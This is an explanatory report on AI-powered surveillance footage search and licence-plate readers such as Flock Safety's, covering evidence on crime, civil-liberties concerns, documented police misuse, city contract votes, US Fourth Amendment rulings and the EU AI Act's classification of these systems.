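The largest figures come from Flock Safety, whose *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* credits the company's products with solving 10% of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees did the study behind the 10% figure with two academics overseeing it, and one of the academics later questioned its methods, according to 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

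The best independent evidence concerns plate readers. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, describe their 2026 working paper in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. They took the month when each of 216 police agencies switched on its first fixed plate reader and compared the agency's crime figures with those of similar agencies that had none. In the following year, vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group. Other property crime didn't fall as much, which makes a general drop in crime a less likely explanation.

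Arrests for vehicle theft are harder to interpret. The share of thefts that police cleared, meaning solved by an arrest, rose by about 16%, but the rise began some months before the cameras were in use, probably because departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. The rise also started from a low base. Police nationally cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts in 2023, so an agency starting at that rate would reach about 9.5%, or roughly one more solved case for every 80 cars stolen.

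The cameras didn't detectably increase the share of stolen cars that police recovered, though recovered cars came back about six hours sooner. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), an article about the same working paper, however, reports that more than 40% of the agencies the company surveyed credited its technology with helping to recover at least half of their stolen vehicles. Both findings can be true if the cameras often helped to find cars that would have turned up anyway. Flock supplied the installation records for the working paper but did not fund it.

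Earlier research on licence plate readers has found mixed results. Neither of two randomised trials of readers mounted on patrol cars in the early 2010s found a fall in vehicle theft, although one found more arrests and recoveries. *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, reviews the later studies. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police seemed to solve more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the gain disappeared once researchers allowed for differences between the cases. Crime fell in Atlantic City after its network grew, but the city had started another crime programme in the same month. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a project that 93 agencies in 27 states had agreed to join. The project ended in June 2024, and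 its page lists no publications.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to searching video by description. The 216 agencies installed their cameras between 2017 and 2023, before Flock's free-text search reached police, so the 11% mostly reflects plate readers checking cars against lists of stolen vehicles. A description such as "person in a red jacket" can't be checked against those lists. But Mourtgos and Adams note that ordinary surveillance cameras help to solve cases when someone retrieves the footage, and text search makes retrieval easier. The benefit could therefore be larger for video than for plates.

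The most striking claims about hours saved come from Flock's customer testimonials and from companies that sell such systems. The New York body-camera study is better evidence that software can cut viewing time, but it doesn't show whether detectives close more burglaries.

### Could a person always have watched?

The first civil-liberties argument is about the loss of practical obscurity, Stanley's term for the protection people used to have because watching them took so much labour. In *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, Stanley (2025) describes a police officer who stands on your street and notes your car, your companions, your beard, and the words on your T-shirt each time you pass. He then imagines an officer like this on every block. He had pointed out a few months earlier that no public would pay for so many officers in places where almost nothing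 happens. The ACLU of Massachusetts similarly says that, because of automation, government is no longer limited by how many people it employs.

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what they said. Schneier argues that phones and bank cards made surveillance cheap enough to do to everybody, but spying still needed someone to listen until AI could summarise the conversations. He adds that saved records let investigators surveil people retroactively, including people nobody had thought of watching at the time. For example, they could list every red sedan that used a road in the past month.

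Stored video does not fit neatly into Schneier's distinction between surveillance and spying. Searching it by description is surveillance, because the results show where someone was and with whom. But this kind of surveillance used to be limited by the labour of going through the recordings, which is the limit Schneier describes for phone taps. Where cameras also record sound, as police body cameras do, searching the transcripts is spying in his sense, because it returns what people said.

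Defenders answer that these people were in public and that an officer could always have watched the same recording. According to the Reason Foundation, Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, who defended Flock in The Atlantic, doubts that compiling images of public conduct is a search in the way that compiling images of private conduct might be. Some of this is clearly right, because the software shows the detective only what the camera recorded, and any colleague with access could have watched the alley footage.

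Police could do this work by hand, but that doesn't mean they would. The Metropolitan Police did put hundreds of people on a job the size of the detective's, but only after the worst riots in years. For anything less, people on camera could expect that nobody would look. A Florida officer, Christopher Goodson, is accused of running more than 700 unauthorised Flock queries on his estranged wife's car between September 2024 and June 2026, about one a day. Checking pictures from every camera in the area by hand each day would have been a full-time job.

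The reply that the software does only what police could already do also conflicts with the case for buying it, because police would then gain nothing from it. The Brown University search impresses people because officers could not have looked through pictures from 70 cameras in time.

The old obscurity protected the man with the ladder as well as the woman visiting a clinic, so its value is still an open question. Lehman also asks how many cameras a department needs before a query amounts to reconstructing someone's movements, and objects that a vague threshold leaves officers unsure what they may do. American courts have begun to address that question in cases about phone location records. Until they settle it, legislators can restore some of the old difficulty of searching, for example by requiring a stronger justification when the offence is minor.

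### Searches that produce suspects

Flock announced a tool in February 2025 that alerts police when suspect vehicles turn up in several states. Flock also offers a search for cars that often travel together. Stanley (2025) argues in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* that these tools mark a change from investigating suspicion to generating it. He objects to police recording everyone's movements and letting an algorithm choose whom to look at, though not to an officer reacting to something odd they notice on the street. He also asks whether any driving pattern can identify criminals without flagging far more innocent people.

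The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, raised a similar alarm about people on foot. It condemned Flock's map-based searches for people by description, which some police were then testing (S.T.O.P., 2026).

Police can fairly reply that witnesses have always given descriptions and that descriptions have always produced suspects. But the burglary detective starts with a crime, a place and a rough date, and can rule out anyone who wasn't near the alley. A search for cars that visit several shops has no such event to check against. Flock argues that trafficking and organised shop theft often cross state lines, so an investigator who waits for a complaint in one town may never see the network. This is a real advantage, but lorry drivers and people with relatives elsewhere also drive between states. Whether the alert is worth having depends on the share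 of flagged cars that belong to criminals, and Stanley complains that the public knows neither the algorithm's logic nor its error rate.

According to TechSpot (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, told reporters that the US Border Patrol uses AI to scan plate-reader data for suspicious driving patterns and pulls over people the software flags.

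### Race, religion and politics in the query

Stanley expects people to use ordinary-language alerts for harmless things, such as learning when the dog jumps on the couch, but also for instructions like "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". More accurate software would not prevent that misuse, because it would follow the instruction more reliably.

Witnesses do mention race, however, and police who left it out of a search would be ignoring part of the description they were given. A reasonable test is whether the query also includes other details that tie a person to an event. A search for a white woman with a grey shirt and blue and white shoes, seen near a robbery at four o'clock, uses race as one of several such details, whereas the query in Stanley's example specifies only race and is not linked to any event.

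Flock blocks some terms of this kind, but the block only stops operators who type them. An operator who wants a list of worshippers can pick the camera opposite a mosque, set the time to Friday at noon and search for "man in a coat".

### Anyone with a camera

According to Stanley, the technologist Simon Willison calculated in December 2024 that a Google model could analyse all 68,000 pictures in his photo library for $1.68. At ten cents for an hour of video, a shop with eight cameras running day and night could have all its footage analysed for about $7,000 a year. The shopkeeper might first use the analysis to look for thieves, and later to check how long each assistant spent on a break. Stanley expects similar monitoring for nearly any rule that an employer or official can enforce by looking at people.

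He also sees benefits in it, because software that runs on the customer's own machine doesn't send recordings to OpenAI or Google and keeps a few large companies from controlling the technology. Small owners also have small archives, so a search of one shop's cameras reveals much less about a person than a search of a city's. The difference shrinks when owners share access, as businesses and police on Flock's network already can.

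### Harm from wrong results and from right ones

Stanley worries that the software may become just reliable enough for people to stop checking it for errors. Something similar happened in Bow Mar, Colorado, in September 2025, according to the Reason Foundation. A Flock camera correctly recorded a truck matching Chrisanna Elser's driving through town around the time a thief took a package from a doorstep. An officer treated that as enough to issue her a summons and declined to look at the dashcam and doorbell video she offered in her defence. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the department dropped the case.

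The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, has documented at least 31 cases in which police stopped innocent drivers after plate-reader errors, sometimes at gunpoint. The camera misread the plate in only about a third of them, and most of the others began when someone entered the wrong information or misunderstood the result. A search for a man in a red jacket leaves more to the officer's judgment, because only resemblance connects the clip to the crime.

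Accurate results can cause other harms. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to locate Edward Abrams-Phillips, who had an outstanding warrant. The search also showed his repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal, and the deputies cited those trips and a claimed smell of the drug as grounds to search his car. A month later, a sheriff's deputy in Texas searched the network nationwide for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. According to City Journal, the Washington Post has counted at least 50 police officers charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, including to follow wives and former girlfriends.

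Mourtgos and Adams point out that this kind of misuse is older than the cameras. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which police officers and staff were fired, resigned or were suspended for misusing confidential databases. Flock says its tools now help catch offenders, and one Georgia department fired five officers in 2026 after the company's audit software flagged their searches. Chad Marlow argues in the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that the number of arrests means little without knowing how many officers misuse the system, since the software might be catching 95% of them or 5%. Flock has not had the tool independently evaluated.

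Lehman accepts that the abuses are real but wants regulation instead of bans. The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The ACLU campaigns for cities to cancel their contracts, but in February 2026 it also published a model law with strict rules for using plate readers.

### People who stay away

Schneier argues that surveillance changes behaviour even when no officer acts on the recordings, because people who know they are constantly watched conform and censor themselves. With footage search, this concern applies mostly to crowds, because a camera on a square records everyone at a demonstration and a search by description can later pick out any of them.

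There is some evidence that police use these networks that way. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found agencies that had logged Flock searches tied to political demonstrations in 2025. The law professor Catherine Crump cites a report that federal agents used cameras to identify people at a gun show, so the concern isn't limited to one side of politics. A log entry about a demonstration may concern an assault that happened there, and the reason an officer enters for the search seldom makes clear whether it does.

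The people who stayed at home are much harder to count. Stanley points to the fear that callers expressed to an abortion rights group's hotline, but people who are already frightened are the most likely to call.

Some supporters of the cameras think the privacy objection is hypocritical. After the small town of Bandera, Texas, abandoned its camera contract, council member Jeff Flowers said that residents who wanted privacy should basically have the council ban all technology, 404 Media reports. Phones do reveal more about most people than street cameras do, but a protester who leaves a phone at home still has to pass the cameras to walk to the square.

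Langley responded more harshly, writing to police clients in December 2025 that Flock and its customers were under attack from activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness". Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, wrote back that he did not feel under attack and that residents who asked him questions were "democracy in action" (Stanley, 2026, *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics*).

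### Contracts that cities ended or kept

The Institute for Justice (2026) counted 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026, excluding places that only paused or changed supplier. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Flock told reporters that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. At that ratio, the 165 departures Secure Justice counted in the first eight months of the year would mean about 1,650 new cities, unless Flock counts departures more narrowly. Flock hasn't published the number of new cities.

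Many councils acted because they had lost control of who searched their cameras. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board reviewed the case of Mountain View, California, where Flock had switched on a setting that opened the city's data to federal agencies. Another setting, active on 29 of the 30 cameras, let more than 250 California agencies run about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. Mountain View's police chief turned off the cameras on 2 February 2026, saying he no longer had confidence in the vendor, and the council ended the contract on 24 February.

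San Diego ended its plate reader programme because of a search by its own police. The department's internal affairs unit had used plate readers in six inquiries into alleged misconduct. In one, it tracked an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The police replied that their policy covers such inquiries and that each had involved a specific allegation. Two council members who had backed the cameras in 2025 then changed their minds, as a third had done in October. On 16 November 2026 the council voted unanimously to end the programme. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw approval for the city's camera-equipped Smart Streetlights, but renewed dozens of other surveillance tools.

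Almost all these votes concerned plate readers, so they are only indirect evidence of how cities view searching video by description. A few mentioned AI. Security Systems News' *City’s break with Flock Safety highlights growing AI privacy debate* reports that Flagstaff, Arizona, voted unanimously in December 2025 to leave after residents raised privacy concerns about the AI in the readers. The council in Avon, Colorado, cancelled by 4 votes to 3 in October 2026 over data security and the use of AI. Others had more ordinary reasons. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew because the tool had become less useful as other local governments left, so each departure may weaken the case for staying.

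After weeks of study and public comment, the city council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 in August 2026 to reject a Flock camera contract (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). The same month, the council in Lansing, Michigan, passed a non-binding resolution to end the city's Flock contracts and sign no similar ones until it had a privacy impact assessment and stronger safeguards (WKAR, 2026, *Lansing City Council asks mayor, police to end use of Flock cameras*).

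Councils that kept the cameras usually cited crime, and several asked for conditions. In July 2026, Cleveland voted 9 to 6 to extend its contract by six months with added privacy protections. Most East Side members voted yes and most West Side members voted no. Michael Polensek, who represents Collinwood, said the city could not let the cameras "go dark", according to WYSU's *Cleveland extends Flock contract 6 months, promises guardrails* (2026). Oakland approved its contract 7 to 1 after significant amendments. Oklahoma City renewed its contract in August over the objection of a member who said that such companies had a history of lying, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (2026). West Hollywood renewed its contract unchanged, perhaps because the Los Angeles County sheriff polices the city and had come to rely on the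 cameras.

A council's vote may not settle what its police can search for. The Berkeley board found that Flock's proposed contract let the company upgrade its platform without the city's consent, and let the city leave early only if Flock broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach within 30 days. Berkeley already had plate readers and was considering adding 16 video cameras, feeds from private cameras and drones, all on the same platform. The board asked the council to require written consent before Flock switched on any feature that changed who could search the city's data or how. Without such a term, a city can approve cameras that read number plates and later find that officers are searching the footage by typing descriptions.

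## When a search needs a warrant in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police therefore usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, or good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The warrant must also specify what police may search. But when a detective searches surveillance footage by typing "man in a red jacket carrying a ladder", that may not count as a "search" under the amendment. If it doesn't, the amendment doesn't require the detective to have a warrant or any reason for the query.

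Since 1967, the main test has been whether police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. For conduct in public, courts usually said no. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it. The Supreme Court held that a driver generally can't expect privacy in movements that anyone on the road could watch. But it left open whether different principles would apply if "dragnet type" surveillance became possible, as MacLean and Zwillinger (2026) explain in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*. (ALPR stands for automated licence plate reader.)

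*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the rule for long records of movement. While investigating a series of robberies, the government obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, with 12,898 location points. The Court held that this was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". A phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Phone companies also keep these records on all their customers, so police can retrace the movements of someone whom nobody suspected at the time.

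The Court added that it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Searchable archives make that exception harder to apply because they let police retrace a person's past movements, as phone location records do. Street cameras, however, don't track people indoors as phones can.

### Planes over Baltimore

In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a private company to photograph about 90% of the city from planes, once a second, for up to 12 hours a day. The company kept the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared as roughly one pixel. After a serious crime, analysts could track people to and from the scene and use ground cameras and license plate readers to identify them.

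The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three other states, ruled on the programme in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (June 2021). A divided court held that accessing the pictures was a search and was unconstitutional without a warrant. The city had argued that people appeared only as anonymous dots and that each track ended at nightfall. Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority, reasoned that police could still identify people by their habits. A dot that leaves a house every morning and returns every evening probably belongs to someone who lives there, so police could link tracks from different days and work out who the person was. The dissenters objected that the trial judge had found the system suitable only for short-term tracking.

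This reasoning applies well to footage search. A camera network also records broken tracks without names, and a search by resemblance can join them. Under the Baltimore ruling, neither the breaks nor the lack of face recognition would be enough to excuse the police from getting a warrant. However, the planes covered almost every street, while a camera network may cover only a few.

### Cameras aimed at one house

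Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to aim a camera on a utility pole at one home for months. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that using three cameras for about 18 months was not a search. The court reasoned that the cameras showed only what a passer-by could have seen and that the public already used similar cameras widely. The judges said they were uneasy about where this reasoning might lead.

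The Colorado Supreme Court reached the opposite result that year in *People v. Tafoya*. Police had recorded continuously for three months with a camera that could film over a backyard fence, and they stored the video for later review. In 2020, Massachusetts' highest court had reached a result similar to Colorado's under its state constitution. In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the judges of the federal appeals court in Boston split three to three on whether recording a house for eight months was a search. The trial judge in that case had excluded the video partly because the system produced a digitally searchable log. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear either *Tuggle* or *Moore-Bush*.

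These cases are only partly useful for search by description because they concern how long police may watch one place, while the detective wants to look briefly at a great many places.

### Chatrie and the location dragnet

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and surveillance footage showed only that he had seemed to be talking on a phone. Police got a warrant ordering Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. They then narrowed the list, got two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and finally obtained names, including Okello Chatrie's.

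The Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. It rejected the government's argument that a few hours of data were too little to count as a search, partly because police could pick the hours they wanted from an all-encompassing database. The ruling goes further than *Carpenter*, which, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), concerned days or months of records.

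The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant met the requirements of probable cause and particularity at each step. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not with the privacy test, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), and Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have found the two later steps of the warrant too loose. A defendant who shows that a warrant was invalid can still lose the case. Here, the trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on it in good faith.

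Both sides of an argument about video can cite *Chatrie*. Like the location database in that case, a city's camera archive lets police choose an hour, and its software reconstructs the past with little effort. But the Court also relied on facts about phones. Google's service recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres, some 720 times a day, and people used the record as a personal journal, which they don't do with a shop's security recordings. The surveillance footage that police started from was not at issue.

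### The split over plate readers

The court decisions closest to footage search concern licence-plate readers, and most favour the police. Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its Flock cameras, which had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months, according to WHRO (2026), a local public broadcaster. A federal judge ruled for the city on 27 January 2026, according to *Favorable Ruling for City of Norfolk in Fourth Amendment Challenge* (2026), a notice from the city's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson. The judge was bound by the Baltimore decision but concluded that Norfolk's cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements. The judge wrote that the answer in Norfolk was "not today", leaving room for a different ruling if the network grew.

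After *Chatrie*, judges began to disagree. In September, a federal court in California ruled in *United States v. Riley* that police investigating two kidnappings did not conduct a search when they obtained four photographs of the defendant's cars from each of two cities. The photographs could not show the complete path of either car. In *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Reason, 2026), the law professor Orin Kerr says *Riley* was the first ruling on Flock cameras after *Chatrie* that he knew of.

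On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill of the federal court in northern Oklahoma ruled the other way in *United States v. Kyle*. A deputy had looked up a car in two plate-reader databases, and Hill could find no reason for it except the car's California plates. He got more than 50 sightings across several states over about a month. Hill held that this was a search and excluded the evidence from a drug case, though she acknowledged that "nearly every court" had decided otherwise. According to Sanders (2026) in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, in late November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and relied on the old rule that drivers have no privacy in their movements on public roads.

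In *Scholl v. Illinois State Police* (Brennan, 2026), decided on 7 December, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by two Cook County drivers over Illinois's plate readers. The federal appeals court held that collecting the plates, as the drivers had described it, was not a search. The state has several hundred readers at fixed points on its expressways. They made 141.6 million detections in one month but don't follow drivers to private places. Miller (2026), in *Isabel's afternoon roundup*, a digest of Illinois news, quotes the questions the court left open. These include whether retrieving the stored data is a search, and whether a denser network, cameras on residential streets, longer storage or access to a nationwide pool would change the answer.

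| Decision | What police collected or obtained | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 127 days of phone records, about 101 locations a day | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | Daytime pictures of about 90% of a city, kept 45 days | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | 475 photographs of one plaintiff's car in four and a half months | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | Phone locations every two minutes or so, for up to two hours | Yes |
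| *Riley*, September 2026 | Eight photographs from two cities | No |
| *Kyle*, October 2026 | More than 50 sightings in about a month, in several states | Yes |
| *Scholl*, December 2026 | Plates on expressways (collection only) | No |

Courts have paid more attention to whether the records follow a person nearly everywhere and reach into private life than to the number of sightings. Norfolk's cameras photographed Schmidt's car about three and a half times a day, roughly twice the rate in *Kyle*, yet he lost and Melisa Kyle won. The spread of the records across several states and the lack of any reason for the search also counted in Kyle's favour, as did *Chatrie*, which the Supreme Court decided five months after the Norfolk ruling.

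According to Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), Kerr argues that the only coherent choices are to treat the use of Flock cameras on public roads as always a search or never one. If the rule depended on how many cameras a town had, police could stay just under the limit, and a rule about combining data from several cameras would be hard to apply. But a judge who accepts this argument has to put eight photographs in a kidnapping case in the same category as a month of someone's travel.

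In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2026) wrote in November that the trend was going against the police. That view now looks premature, because the Alabama and Seventh Circuit decisions came afterwards. The Norfolk appeal is before the Fourth Circuit, and the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits also have cases. Crocker (2026), in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes another in the Sixth Circuit, where the EFF and the ACLU want judges to require a warrant. If those courts disagree with the Seventh Circuit, the Supreme Court will be more likely to take up the question.

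### Three searches by description

None of these rulings involved searching video with a typed description of a person, and no court appears to have decided whether doing so is a Fourth Amendment search. The existing decisions still make some outcomes much more likely than others.

A detective who searches footage from the street where a burglary happened, for the hour when a witness saw the man, almost certainly needs no warrant. The search gives police less than they obtained in *Riley*, and an officer on the pavement could have seen all of it. A defence lawyer could cite *Chatrie*, where the first step also covered a small area for an hour. But a phone location record is part of a series that tracks its owner home, while the street's cameras lose sight of the man when he turns the corner.

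**One described person across a city for 30 days.** It is uncertain whether this search needs a warrant, and the detective would be wise to get one. The typed description alone returns unconnected clips of many people in red jackets. The constitutional problem grows when the detective clicks on the right man and asks for every track that resembles him. The window cleaner in the earlier example left 240 tracks in a month, nearly five times as many sightings as in *Kyle*. Cameras that film pedestrians can also show who entered a clinic or a church, which the expressway cameras in *Scholl* could not.

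The police could reasonably reply that the cameras leave gaps, which helped Norfolk win, and that many of the clips will show the wrong man. The second reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Supreme Court in *Carpenter* rejected the idea that police are not conducting a search if they have to draw inferences from imprecise data. The Baltimore ruling also depended on inference.

**Queries not tied to a crime.** An officer might ask for everyone who left a mosque last Friday, or everyone in a hooded top near a school. If the query counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, police could hardly ever get a warrant for it, because a judge can't find probable cause without a crime. If it doesn't, the amendment requires no justification. Other parts of the Constitution would still apply, such as the bars on racial discrimination and on punishing speech or religion, but a person in the results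 would have to find out about the query before challenging it.

*Kyle* comes closest because the deputy had only an out-of-state plate, but he still began with one car. In *Chatrie*, the search covered everyone nearby, but police were investigating a robbery and had a warrant.

The cases also don't settle whether courts should examine the indexing of the footage or the later query. The *Scholl* court treated collection and retrieval as separate questions, so a court could allow a city to build the index and still require a warrant to search it. Even when a warrant is normally required, police may act without one in an emergency, such as the first hours after a child disappears.

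### What state and local laws require

Legislators can require authorisation without waiting for the courts. Illinois, for example, lets police retrieve expressway plate images without asking a judge, but only for listed purposes, including vehicle hijacking, vehicle theft, terrorism, highway safety and forcible felonies. State law counts burglary as a forcible felony, so the detective's case would qualify, while a shoplifting case generally wouldn't. Virginia's 2025 law similarly allows searches in a criminal investigation on reasonable suspicion that someone has committed a crime, a lower standard than probable cause.

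Plate-reader laws mostly don't cover a search for a man in a red jacket. California defines a plate-reader system as one that converts images of registration plates into data. Virginia's definition also includes images of vehicles, so it probably covers a search for a "blue car spray-painted with yellow graffiti", but not one for a pedestrian. A city could therefore have strict rules for its plate readers and none for a video camera on the same pole that finds people by their clothes, even if both have the same search box.

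Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the best-known biometric law, requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the eye, hand or face. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair colour and tattoos, so it doesn't cover an officer's query for "male with tattoos". It also doesn't apply to government agencies. A shop customer might argue that an embedding that can find the same person on another camera works like a face scan, and the argument would be strongest if the software had used the face to make the embedding. Washington's 2017 biometric law rules out most of this argument by excluding video and data generated from video.

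Some laws require a judge's approval for police use of face recognition. Since 2021, Washington State has required a warrant to use it for ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking, with exceptions such as emergencies. Tracking a man for a month by his jacket and build would produce much the same record, but the law would not apply because the software would not compare faces.

Local surveillance ordinances cover almost any device or software that collects information about people, so it matters less whether a tool searches for plates, faces or clothing. Oakland, Berkeley, Seattle, San Diego and other cities require the council to approve surveillance technology and a policy for its use. San Diego's November vote on its streetlight cameras took place under such an ordinance. Oakland also requires fresh approval when the city wants to use an existing tool in a way the council hasn't approved.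 Adding free-text search to old cameras seems to be such a use, although a vendor may describe it as an update. Once the council has approved a tool, nobody outside the police department has to approve individual searches.

### When a private network does the searching

New Orleans passed one of the few local rules that clearly covered tracking by clothing. In December 2020, its council barred the city from using face recognition and "characteristic tracking", software that tracks people or objects by features such as colour, size or clothing. In 2022, it loosened the ordinance to let police request face recognition searches in violent-crime cases. The ordinance applied to the city, but much of the camera network was not city-owned.

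The non-profit Project NOLA runs thousands of cameras in New Orleans, many on homes, businesses and churches whose owners have agreed to host them. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that some of the cameras had been scanning passers-by for faces on a watch list and sending alerts to officers' phones, and that the alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. The police had no formal contract with the organisation. Their chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April to review whether they complied with the ordinance.

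The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and people acting as its agents, so it doesn't stop a shopkeeper from searching the shop's own video for any reason and giving the results to the police. If Project NOLA's staff noticed a burglary, typed a description and sent the clip to a detective, a court would probably find no government search. If the detective phoned and asked them to look for a man in a red jacket, the staff would be closer to acting as the detective's agents. Courts generally consider whether the government encouraged the search and whether the private party meant to help the police or had purposes of its own. A network that exists to help solve crimes would have trouble showing that it had purposes of its own.

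Police may need a warrant even when a private company holds the records or operates the cameras. Phone companies and Google held the records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, and a contractor flew the planes in Baltimore. In each case, the court examined what the police gained access to. But the phone companies and Google had millions of customers who had not chosen to share their movements with police, whereas the owner of a camera on a bar can consent to share its recordings. No court seems to have ruled on whether the owners' consent is still enough when thousands of cameras are combined in one searchable network.

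## How the EU AI Act classifies these searches

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts systems into categories that determine the duties that apply to them, whereas American judges decide case by case whether a search of footage needs a warrant. A system's category depends on the kind of data the software uses and what its maker intends it for, and hardly at all on the number of cameras or how much a search reveals. If the burglary detective worked in Hamburg, searching 30 million tracks for a man in a red jacket would probably fall outside the Act's main duties, but comparing one face from one camera with an album of 50 convicted burglars would be subject to them.

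Article 5 of the Act bans a few practices. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses. Companies may sell systems for these uses, and police may adopt them, if the systems meet requirements on accuracy, documentation, logging and human oversight. Most software is in neither group and is subject to few requirements.

The duties apply to two kinds of organisation. A provider (Article 3(3)) develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. A deployer (Article 3(4)) uses the system in its work. Axis would be the provider of its footage search, and a police force that bought it would be the deployer. A householder who searches doorbell clips for a parcel has no duties, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

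Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including in advertising and sales material as well as in the instructions. A vendor therefore can't rely on a disclaimer in the manual if its brochure promises something else. If Flock sold FreeForm in Europe, its offer of alerts "when your suspect appears" would be evidence of the product's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a customer who puts a system that isn't high-risk to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

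### What the software does with biometric data

| Term | Article | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric data | 3(34) | Personal data that technical processing derives from someone's body or behaviour, such as a face or a way of walking |
| Remote biometric identification | 3(41) | Identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database |
| Real-time and post | 3(42), 3(43) | Real-time identification happens without significant delay. Post identification is any other, such as a search of recordings |
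| Biometric categorisation | 3(40) | Using biometric data to sort people into groups, such as age bands |
| Emotion recognition | 3(39) | Using biometric data to identify or infer emotions or intentions |

EU data-protection law treats data about a person's body or behaviour as biometric only if they allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The AI Act has no such condition, so a measurement of someone's walk can count as biometric data even if it isn't enough to identify them.

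Point 1 of Annex III classifies remote biometric identification and emotion recognition as high-risk. Biometric categorisation is high-risk only if the software infers a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnic origin or health. Sorting people by age or sex is not high-risk, although Article 50 requires a shop that does it to tell the people affected. Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote identification match before anyone acts on it, but national law can exempt police from this rule.

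### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(h) is the ban that applies most directly to cameras. It prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in serious crimes listed in Annex II. That list includes murder and armed robbery but not ordinary burglary, so the detective could not use live cameras to search for the burglar's face.

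Article 5(1)(g) bans software that uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban does not stop police from labelling or filtering images they have lawfully acquired. Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

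Article 5(1)(e) could affect how a vendor builds its index. It bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. An index that stored a face embedding for every passer-by would closely resemble such a database. The case for applying the ban is much weaker if the index stores whole-body crops that nobody can search by face.

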